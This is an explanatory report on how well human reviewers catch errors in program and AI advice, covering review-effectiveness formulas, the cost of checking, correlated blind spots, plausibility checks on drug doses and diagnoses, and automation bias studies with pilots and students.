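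Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, report real figures that fit the formula. They asked people and language models 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. For each question, they took the most common answer among three people. On their own, the people were right 62.5 percent of the time and Sonnet, one of the models, 65.3 percent.

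The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of questions, which is p·d. The reverse was true on 15.5 percent, which is (1 − p)·f. Here d was 36.7 percent and f was about 24 percent. Replacing Sonnet's answers with the people's would have corrected many errors but introduced slightly more.

But these people had not seen Sonnet's answers, so the figures measure how often they answered correctly, not how well they reviewed advice. In another condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. They were right on only 20.6 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but they were also wrong on fewer of the questions that it got right. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent. The comparison is observational, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes, so the percentages do not carry over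 to a narrow expert system. They do show that d and f can fall together, which cannot be seen from overall accuracy alone.

Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet's answer or the unassisted person's would have reached 78 percent. Shi and colleagues tried to get close to this with automatic rules that chose between the two answers using signals such as each source's confidence. Across 260 combinations of task, signal and method, even the best rule for each did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the better single source. People often knew enough to correct the model, but nobody had a reliable way to tell when they did.

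### Reviewers adjust to the program

The worked example kept d fixed while p changed, but reviewers may check less carefully when they expect fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend checking a computer's draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where V is the checking time and κ is the average time needed to find one. The worker chooses the checking time that minimizes the expected total loss in minutes, including the loss from errors that get through.

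In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. Above that level, a worker who knows the true error rate will let errors through in 0.85 percent of drafts, however high that rate is. The share of errors caught therefore falls as the drafts improve, from 83 percent when 5 percent of drafts are wrong to 58 percent when 2 percent are wrong and 15 percent when 1 percent are wrong. Within this range, a better program saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate.

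This is a sensible trade-off between the effort of checking and the harm from missed errors. A worker who underestimates the error rate will check too little even by this standard. Lijo tested that prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its real value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The model also leaves out the possibility that checking spoils a sound draft. In practice f may fall along with d, since a reviewer who barely looks at the advice will change little of it.

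### Weighing harm and cost

The error rate counts every wrong decision equally, although some do much more harm than others. Let A be the average harm that the errors caught by a reviewer would have done, and let B be the average harm done when the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one. Review reduces total harm if p·d·A is greater than (1 − p)·f·B.

In the 1 percent example, the reviewer corrects 60 recommendations and spoils 99. Review is still worthwhile if a corrected error would have done more than 1.65 times as much harm as a spoiled answer. This could easily be true of a prescribing program if physicians catch dangerous doses and their own mistakes are choices of a slightly less effective antibiotic. It would be false if they mostly corrected trivial errors and occasionally removed a drug the patient needed to survive. The catch rate may also vary with the size of the error.

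Review also takes time. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile when the reduction in the chance of error multiplied by the loss from an error exceeds the cost of the review. In the 5 percent example, review lowers the error rate by 2.05 percentage points, so the loss from an error must be about 49 times the cost of a review. If a review takes five minutes, an error must cause at least four hours of work or an equivalent loss. A misread payment amount will often meet that test, and a misspelled product description probably won't, so review can be worthwhile for one item on an invoice and not for another, even when the software reads both with the same accuracy.

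### Comparison with the person working unaided

The formula compares reviewed advice with the program acting alone. A hospital deciding whether to install a program already has physicians who make these decisions, so it also needs to know their error rate without the program. If they are wrong 2 percent of the time unaided and 2.95 percent of the time when reviewing the program's advice, installing the program has increased the hospital's errors, even though review results in fewer errors than the program would make alone.

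Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. The updated analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), finds the same pattern. Across 1,955 results, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine results from different tasks. Across the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

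These averages do not support the idea that adding a person or a program always helps. They combine widely varying results from many kinds of task and collaboration, most of them unlike a specialist reviewing a rule-based system. An experiment can show whether the person or the program performs better, but this is harder to know before buying the program.

A person working with an AI system can do better than either alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined the narrow legal task of checking whether a request for a default judgment (a ruling against a party who has not responded to a lawsuit) meets a list of requirements. Unassisted people did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. People working with the assistant closed this gap, and on most requirements they did better than the assistant alone. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted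 some where unassisted reviewers had reached the right answer.

### Shared blind spots

A second check is most useful when the two checkers fail on different cases. If a program and a reviewer each miss 10 percent of problems, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of problems will get past both. If they miss the same problems, 10 percent will get past both, because the reviewer catches nothing the program missed.

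Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analyze the cases between these extremes. They consider radiologists who read breast X-rays with a tool that marks suspicious features. The tool recognizes patterns in images, but their equation for its user's errors has the same form as the one above and applies to advisory systems generally. Their example uses invented but realistic numbers and covers only patients who have cancer.

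| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Tool fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader recalls the patient when the tool has failed | 82% | 10% |

Suppose a hospital tests its readers by removing the tool's marks from a random selection of cancers. The readers would catch about 75 percent of them (0.9 × 82 percent + 0.1 × 10 percent). But they would catch only about 54 percent of the cancers the tool really misses, because difficult cases make up 10 percent of all cancers and about 39 percent of the tool's failures. The tool and the reader would both miss 4.8 percent of cancers, compared with 2.6 percent if their failures were independent. The difference of 2.2 percentage points is the covariance between the tool's chance of failure and the reader's, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together.

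The same example shows that improving a program helps most in difficult cases. Strigini and colleagues calculate that the reader will miss 18.9 percent of all cancers, including some that the tool has marked. If engineers made the tool's failures ten times rarer in easy cases, the figure would fall only to 18.7 percent, because readers already catch most of those failures. The same improvement in difficult cases, which are only a tenth of the total, would lower it to 17.1 percent.

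A rule-based system is prone to this problem when its reviewers have the same training as the specialists who wrote its rules, and d is then lowest where the model fails. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that language models' errors were also positively correlated with human errors, quite strongly in forecasting and more modestly in a set of social science studies. Instructing the models to reason differently from people did not reliably remove the correlation. People may still be better second checkers than another machine, because Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two language models overlapped more than those of a person and a model.

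Agreement can also make a reviewer too confident. A physician who forms an opinion from a laboratory report may take the program's matching conclusion as independent confirmation, even though the program used the same report. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake "correlation neglect" and analyzes it mathematically. In its model, a person advised by a machine can do better than either alone only if the information they use does not overlap too much.

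### Counting the outcomes

An organization can apply these ideas only if it knows its own values of p, d and f. Lonkar proposes recording four outcomes of review: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes a right answer unnecessarily, or escalates an unresolved case. The organization also has to count the most common outcome, a right answer that the reviewer leaves alone, because f is a share of all right answers.

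Many organizations could easily count overrides, and the ICO expects them to log them with reasons. But a manager can learn little from the count alone. In the 1 percent example, the reviewer changes 159 of 10,000 recommendations, and 99 of those changes make matters worse. A manager who saw only the total might take it as proof that the safeguard works, so someone has to check afterward which changes were right.

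Approvals need checking too, because wrong and correct ones look identical in the log. If every uncorrected error in the 5 percent example was an approval, the reviewer approved 9,605 recommendations, of which 200 were wrong. An auditor who examined a tenth of these approvals would expect to find about 20 errors. The EDPS checklist suggests a sample of about this size, covering different types of outcome. It also recommends periodically testing people without the system, which would show how often they make errors unaided.

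Leaving out escalated cases can distort a reviewer's catch rate. Suppose a reviewer receives 500 wrong recommendations, corrects 300, accepts 100 and escalates 100 to a second person. The catch rate is 75 percent among the cases the reviewer settled but 60 percent among all 500, and the final rate depends on what the second person decides. If the organization counts only settled cases, a reviewer could appear to improve by escalating more of the difficult ones.

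Confirming that a program's error rate is low requires a large audit. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below some value q, an auditor must check about 3/q recommendations and find no errors. For the break-even rate of 1.6 percent, that is roughly 180 recommendations. For a rate of 0.1 percent, Lonkar puts the number at about 2,995, and higher if many of the cases are similar, such as invoices from a single supplier.

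The auditors also need a standard for which answers are correct. In the MYCIN evaluation, eight specialists split evenly over whether one patient needed a second drug. If a physician reviewing the program's advice had added that drug, four of the specialists would have counted the change as correcting an error, and the other four might have counted it as introducing one.

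## Which errors a reviewer notices: answers in and out of the right ballpark

The earlier calculations used a single catch rate for all wrong recommendations, but reviewers notice some errors far more often than others. A pharmacist may stop nearly every tenfold overdose but miss almost every dose that is 10 percent too high. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed errors do.

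### Two claims about the ballpark

An answer in the right ballpark is roughly right. In arguments for advisory use, the word "ballpark" can support two different claims. The first is that a roughly right answer is useful because a person can work out the rest. For example, a program that narrows an illness down to ten possible diseases has helped the physician, even if it cannot tell which one the patient has. The second is that a wildly wrong answer is harmless because a person will notice the error.

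Researchers can test whether rough answers are useful by giving some to people and seeing whether the final decisions improve. They need a different experiment to test whether wild answers are harmless: they have to plant some and count how many get past reviewers.

A ballpark error is an answer so unreasonable that a competent reviewer can see it is wrong without redoing the work. A plausible error is a wrong answer that looks reasonable to a competent reviewer. For example, a dose that is twice what a patient should get is too far off to be useful, but it won't attract attention if heavier patients normally take that amount.

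### Finishing a rough diagnosis

The best early evidence on rough answers comes from programs that list possible diagnoses. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested four commercial internal medicine programs: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult real cases. Each program then produced a ranked list of diagnoses for each case, and so did the experts.

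The programs' lists included the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19 to 37 percent of the diagnoses on a list were relevant, so a physician reading a list of 20 would have to pick out about four to seven useful ones. The programs also left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable. But each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but judged relevant when they saw them. This is evidence that rough answers can be useful, even to specialists. Kassirer's editorial in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994), gave the programs a C.

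Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs were suitable for physicians who could use the relevant information and ignore the rest, but they did not test whether physicians could do this. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) came closer to testing this in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*. Their 216 participants, from three medical centers, were divided equally among faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Each participant worked through nine difficult cases from a set of 36, first unaided and then with either Iliad or QMR, and listed possible diagnoses both times.

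The correct diagnosis was on 39.5 percent of participants' lists before the consultation and 45.4 percent afterward. Participants added it in 232 cases and dropped it in 117, so the losses canceled half of the gains. Those who had missed it added it about 20 percent of the time, while those who already had it dropped it about 15 percent of the time. Evidently, a list of mostly irrelevant diseases can lead people away from a right answer as well as toward one.

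The study had no group that reconsidered each case without a program, so some of the changes may have come from the second look. The score for the quality of the whole list improved more than twice as much with QMR as with Iliad. Students gained more than residents and faculty, although they presumably knew less about which suggestions to ignore.

A narrower program seems to have helped more. *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors* (2016) describes a test in which 26 clinicians each diagnosed eight cases in one specialty, children's joint and immune diseases. Even with textbooks and the web available, they left both the correct diagnosis and its general category off their lists 28 percent of the time. With the program, this fell to 15 percent. Emergency physicians improved more than general pediatricians and rheumatologists. The cases were easier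 than those in the Friedman study, so the results are only loosely comparable, but the difference is what one would expect if a short list of relevant diseases is easier to complete than a long, mixed one.

The timing of advice also matters. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014) reports a trial with 297 British general practitioners. A list of possible diagnoses raised accuracy by six percentage points when the doctors saw it before they began gathering information. When they saw the alternatives only after giving their own diagnosis, accuracy did not improve significantly.

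DXplain is still in use. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two chatbots on 36 patient cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72 percent of cases, ChatGPT in 64 percent and Gemini in 58 percent, according to Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*. Much stronger models have since replaced both chatbots, so the ranking is out of date, but the DXplain figure is still informative. After four decades of development, its list lacked the right disease in more than a quarter of cases, and a physician cannot tell from the list alone when the right disease is missing.

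### How a quick plausibility check works

In a plausibility check, the reviewer recognizes what kind of quantity the answer is, recalls or estimates the values it could reasonably take, and looks again if the answer falls outside them. The officers who doubted the missile warning from Thule made this kind of check, since they thought a Soviet attack very unlikely whatever the radar showed.

To notice errors, a reviewer needs both general knowledge, such as a drug's usual adult dose or the fact that a probability cannot exceed 1, and knowledge of the case. If ordinary doses of a drug run from 50 to 200 milligrams, a reviewer who knows only that range will accept 200 milligrams for a patient who needs 100. A reviewer who also knows the patient's weight and works out the dose will see the error, but only by redoing the program's work. A quick check against general knowledge can therefore show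 that an answer is probably wrong, but it cannot confirm that an answer is right.

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, measured how often people notice errors of different sizes. They gave American college students short arithmetic problems and an on-screen calculator that showed wrong answers to some of the problems. Half the students saw the problems as bare numbers, and half saw them in familiar settings, such as working out a grandmother's age from two dates. Students counted as suspicious if they retyped the calculation or entered the correct answer instead of the displayed one.

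| Problem | Correct answer | Answer shown | Calculator users who became suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in 1994 of a woman born in 1942 | 52 | 60 (15% too high) | 21% |
| The same problem | 52 | 114 (120% too high) | 61% |
| Tuition per credit hour ($6,766 ÷ 12) | $563.83 | $648 (15% too high) | 7% |
| The same problem | $563.83 | about $1,240 (120% too high) | 15% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% |
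| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% |

Larger errors aroused more suspicion, but 85 percent of users accepted a tuition figure more than twice the true one. LaCour and colleagues attribute the difference between the age and tuition problems to the greater difficulty of the division. Another likely reason is that most people know roughly how long people live, while few students have a firm idea of what a credit hour costs.

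Comparing their experiments, the researchers found that the larger error raised suspicion among students who saw the problem in a familiar setting but made no significant difference to those who saw only bare numbers. A larger error therefore seems to be easier to notice mainly when the reviewer knows what the number stands for. Students with better mathematical knowledge also noticed more of the errors. In a third experiment, the chance of winning a gift card improved students' mathematics but did not make them more suspicious of the calculator.

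The participants were students doing exercises with a calculator, which is almost always right, whereas a pharmacist checking a prescription has more knowledge and more reason to look closely. But the study counted suspicion generously, because a student who re-entered the calculation and then accepted the same wrong answer still counted as suspicious. The results give reason to doubt that people will notice an error just because it is large. Earlier research cited by LaCour and colleagues found that students almost never estimate an answer before calculating it, so many students in this study may have had no range in mind to compare the calculator's answer with.

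### Physicians and extreme doses

The closest medical evidence covers only the extreme end of the scale. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician chose a dose of fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI system.

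Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two that were dangerously high or low, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already raised. The researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Physicians said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe doses. The figure rises to 92 percent if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. This is good evidence that competent people notice very large errors, although physicians did neither for about one unsafe dose in twelve.

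Two features of the experiment probably made the errors easier to see. The researchers counted only extreme doses as unsafe, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how often physicians would stop a bad dose. Each physician had also just chosen a dose, which they could compare with the recommendation. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians fit this explanation. These physicians looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but they did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often, as they might have if they had needed to work out what was wrong.

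The physicians also said they would stop 29 percent of the safe doses. If they kept these rates with a system that gave 100 unsafe recommendations in every 10,000, they would stop 83 unsafe doses and about 2,870 safe ones. In practice they would probably grow less suspicious of such a system. Stopping a safe dose is not always a mistake, since nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis and the physician's own choice may be just as good.

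Pharmacists often go beyond a quick check. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* (2026), a study of a health center in Saudi Arabia, found errors in more than a quarter of children's prescriptions, most of them wrong doses. Staff intercepted most of the errors before they reached the child. Pharmacists found them by consulting reference works, recalculating doses independently and using their clinical judgment. Children's doses depend on weight, so the same dose in milligrams may be right for one child and far too much for another. The high interception rate is therefore evidence for careful checking more than for quick review.

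### Harm and visibility in drug doses

An invented example shows how much of the danger a quick check can remove. Suppose a program recommends doses of a drug, and the right dose is 100 milligrams. It sometimes makes small errors, such as 110 milligrams, and less often medium ones, such as 200. Rarely, it makes a gross error, such as 1,000 milligrams, because someone has misplaced a decimal point. One unit of harm is the average harm from one small error.

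| Error | Share of cases | Harm per error | Expected harm per case without review | Share the reviewer misses | Expected harm per case after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4% | 1 | 0.04 | 95% | 0.038 |
| Middling | 1% | 20 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.12 |
| Gross | 0.2% | 100 | 0.20 | 5% | 0.01 |
| Total | 5.2% | | 0.44 | | about 0.17 |

Expected harm without review is the share of cases with an error multiplied by the harm per error. Multiplying this by the share of errors the reviewer misses gives the harm that remains after review. The calculation assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they notice and never makes a correct dose wrong.

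Review cuts the expected harm by about 60 percent, even though the reviewer catches only 15 percent of the errors. In 10,000 cases the program makes 520 errors, and the reviewer catches 20 small ones, 40 middling ones and 19 gross ones. This reviewer would look nearly useless if judged by the error rate alone, as in the formula for review.

Most of the harm that remains after review comes from the middling errors, which then do twelve times as much harm in total as the gross errors, although the two do equal harm without review. A reviewer who learned to catch every gross error would reduce the expected harm by only 0.01 more, while catching 60 percent of the middling errors instead of 40 percent would reduce it by 0.04.

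In this example, the most harmful errors are also the easiest to see, which helps the reviewer. Suppose the gross harm came instead from giving an ordinary dose to patients whose kidneys could not clear the drug. The prescription would look normal, and a reviewer might miss these errors as often as the middling ones. The harm remaining from this group would then be 0.12 instead of 0.01, and the total would rise to about 0.28.

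Errors of this kind occur in prescribing. *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors* (2025), an analysis of pharmacists' interventions, found a high error rate for digestive drugs. The most frequent problem was adjusting the dose of famotidine, which reduces stomach acid, for patients with poor kidney function. A pharmacist has no reason to question a standard dose of famotidine without seeing the patient's kidney tests as well as the prescription.

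The harm an error does also depends on the drug, and cancer drugs can be dangerous at doses not far above the effective one. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* (2012) examined 60 reported errors with injected or infused cancer drugs. Doctors made 25 of them when prescribing or transcribing an order, and 18 of those were doses that were too high. All 25 got past the pharmacy and the nurses and reached the patient. Staff learned of them when the patient had a bad reaction, or when a professional or the patient noticed the mistake later. These reports show that several trained people can handle a serious overdose without noticing it, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often staff catch errors, because people may not report a mistake that a pharmacist corrects at once.

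### What a recommendation leaves out

Checking whether an answer is in the right ballpark doesn't help a reviewer notice an omission, because everything in the recommendation may be right. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the best-known example. A user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, and MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline "and nothing else". The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

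*Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, explains that MYCIN's rules lead from facts about the patient to a treatment, but the program does not predict what will happen to the patient during it. In this case, while the antibiotic is killing the bacteria, damage to the patient's intestines causes a loss of fluid that is likely to be fatal. The specialists who supplied the rules had considered the drugs' effects, so the lack of prediction usually did not matter for the infections they had in mind. McCarthy thought the missing knowledge would be difficult to add because AI researchers had no good way to represent events that happen at the same time.

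A physician checking whether MYCIN's recommendation is plausible would find nothing wrong with it. Tetracycline is a reasonable drug for cholera, and two weeks is a normal length for a course of antibiotics. To notice the problem, the physician has to think about the whole treatment and ask what else the patient needs.

McCarthy wrote that the physician "will presumably know that the diarrhea has to be treated" and will look elsewhere for how to do it. More generally, he thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided its user had some and understood the program's limitations. His example is therefore partly a defense of advisory use. The program's advice would be deadly if a machine carried it out alone, but it could be a useful part of the treatment if the person using it knew the rest.

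This is an expectation about physicians, not a finding, but it is easy to accept for cholera. Fluid replacement is the central part of treatment, so a physician who knows anything about cholera will probably think of it. Cholera is also outside the blood infections and meningitis that MYCIN covered. A user who knew this would have been on guard, or would have treated the output as an answer only to the question of which antibiotic to give. It is less safe to assume that a physician will notice when the output omits a blood test, or a second drug that only some specialists would add.

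When McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers, some said yes, if someone kept its knowledge base up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that this second view came partly from programmers' habit of thinking that users are idiots, but he allowed that even a narrow program might need some common sense to be useful.

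Some gaps in MYCIN's knowledge were easy to see. If a user entered a bacterium that was missing from its list, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, the program displayed "unrecognized response", and the physician knew that MYCIN could not help. The cholera case was more dangerous because the program recognized the organism and gave an answer that looked complete.

Systems that give warnings can fail without showing anything. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine faults in rule-based medical alerts. Some alerts appeared when they should not have, and others failed to appear when they should have. A common cause was a list of the routes by which a drug enters the body that wrongly included routes that do not carry it into the bloodstream. For example, a rule that reminds physicians to prescribe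 an antibiotic might stay inactive because the patient is already using the same drug as an eye ointment. A physician can see and dismiss an unnecessary alert, but when an alert is missing, the screen looks the same as when there is no problem. Someone prone to automation bias may then conclude that all is well.

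## How wrong advice affects the person reviewing it

A reviewer who knows enough to correct a program's mistake may still accept it, because seeing the program's answer changes what the reviewer looks at and thinks about. When this happens, reviewers catch fewer mistakes than we would expect from how well they do the task on their own.

### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without enough checking. *Automation*, psychologist Linda Skitka's report to NASA on her group's experiments, describes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. For example, a physician might prescribe an unsuitable drug because a program recommended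 it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. A physician might overlook an allergy, for instance, because no alert appeared.

A person may make an error of commission because they never look at the contrary evidence, look at it but discount it, or look at it without taking it in.

Relying on a program is not in itself a bias. If a program is right 99 times in 100 and a check takes ten minutes, a sensible person will accept some of its advice unchecked and will occasionally be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) states the usual standard, that trust should match the aid's actual reliability, and calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, apply the same standard to physicians, who should check a program's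 recommendations as closely as its accuracy warrants.

A wrong decision is not enough to show automation bias, since the person might have made the same mistake unaided or had no way to discover it. Researchers can test for the bias by giving the same cases to people with and without the advice, or by putting the contradicting information in plain view, where checking it takes almost no effort.

How much people say they trust a system is not a good measure of how well they handle its wrong advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment with mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. Participants in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* successfully adjusted their trust to the system they were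 using, yet their performance suffered. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which people start from a suggested answer and don't move far enough from it.

### Thirty pilots and three versions of a flight planner

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*, published by Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy in 1994, reports the experiment closest to advisory use of an incomplete model. The 30 volunteers were pilots from eight airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. In each of four cases, bad weather lay on an aircraft's planned route, and the pilot decided what the aircraft should do. A map showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and the computer worked out the flight time and fuel for any route the pilot entered.

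The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program. One group could only sketch routes on the map. Another could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third group had both tools, and the computer automatically showed them a suggested route at the start of each case.

| Number of pilots out of 10 | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestion |
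|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: took the less efficient southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: took a northern route like the computer's | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Case 3 tested brittleness. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio in summer, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. That route would have been acceptable if the storms had developed exactly as predicted, but summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two might have merged. A western route was better, but the program didn't suggest it automatically because its default limits allowed no turbulence or precipitation. It would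 find that route if the pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation.

Four of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion chose the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who sketched their own routes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a version of the study by Smith, McCoy and colleagues that NASA issued, says that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is right, but it rests on a difference of three pilots. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30. If the design had no effect on the choice of route, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about three experiments out of ten.

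The results of case 1 make the effect more believable. All 30 pilots flew north of a line of storms, but 18 of the 20 who could get suggestions took the computer's route, which ran close to the storms, while most of the pilots who sketched their own routes kept farther away. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. Pilots who sketched had to choose the route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in, saw how near one leg came to the forecast storm and asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Those with a suggestion mostly looked at the whole route on the national map and decided it was fine. Both choices were reasonable in this case, so the suggestion did no harm, but it led experienced pilots to think less about a risk they understood. The researchers had not predicted the effect in case 1, and they admitted that they had neglected the uncertainty of the weather when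 they designed the case, much as these pilots did.

In case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, so they did not accept the advice blindly. Several of them produced the western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then fell back on the eastern route, apparently without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of these pilots said afterward that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

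Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Pilots treated the advice as the default and kept it once they had found a fault in the alternative. Exploring alternatives is thus not reliable evidence of a careful review, since by that measure the automatic group did the best work in case 3. The pilots' behavior also shows how the third premise of the argument for advisory use can fail when the second holds. They knew that forecasts are unreliable, but some of them did not apply that knowledge to the program's route.

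Only one sketching pilot chose the eastern route, and he did so without any suggestion. He picked each next point by asking which was farther from the nearest storm, so he never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. When he talked about the case later, he too preferred the western route.

In case 2, some pilots without advice chose a worse route. They could pass north or south of a line of storms, and the southern storm looked smaller, but there were headwinds to the south. Four of the sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. The computer's calculation included the winds, and everyone who received the automatic suggestion went north. The difference between four pilots and none is also small, with a p-value of about 0.09 on the same test. In case 3, one sketching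 pilot flew so far around the storms that he used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required.

In case 4, the choice was between a slightly shorter route and a slightly safer one, and the three groups did not clearly differ.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports that the researchers then repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and monitor flights. Smith and colleagues discussed both groups in their 1997 paper on brittleness. They concluded that a recommendation given early, while people are still assessing a problem, affects how they understand the situation and judge the alternatives, and that a poor one can strongly push them toward a poor decision. This fits the trial in which British general practitioners benefited from a list of diagnoses only if they saw it before they started gathering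 information. Early advice has more influence whether it is right or wrong, and asking for the person's own answer first, as a critiquing system does, reduces that influence in both cases.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

The flight planner gave its users one piece of bad advice, so the experiment can't show how often people fail to correct a program that is usually right. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this in a 1999 laboratory study. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

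Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right, so the students could check any instruction at a glance. Skitka gives the average results.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
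|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The last figure for the wrong instructions is the one that the unaided group's total implies.)

Students using the aid followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions and missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent of the same events for students without it. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported these three figures as a warning to airlines but did not mention that the students with the aid did better overall.

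Both results matter to someone deciding whether to install such an aid. Its users gave about eleven more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. If the students had kept the same rates of correct response with a less accurate aid, they would have had no net benefit once it failed on about a fifth of events. But the losses all came on the 12 events where the aid failed and a human reviewer was needed, and on those the students did much worse than people who never had the aid.

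The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when 94 percent were. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The students seem to have failed more because they handed over the task than because they held a mistaken belief about the aid.

A second experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, tested three precautions: adding a partner who also watched for problems, telling people that they must verify the aid's directives, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive. None of these made a difference to either kind of error.

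Students playing with a joystick have little at stake, but professional pilots have made similar errors in more realistic simulators. In one study, the warning display falsely showed an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand to look for five other signs of fire. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterward that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

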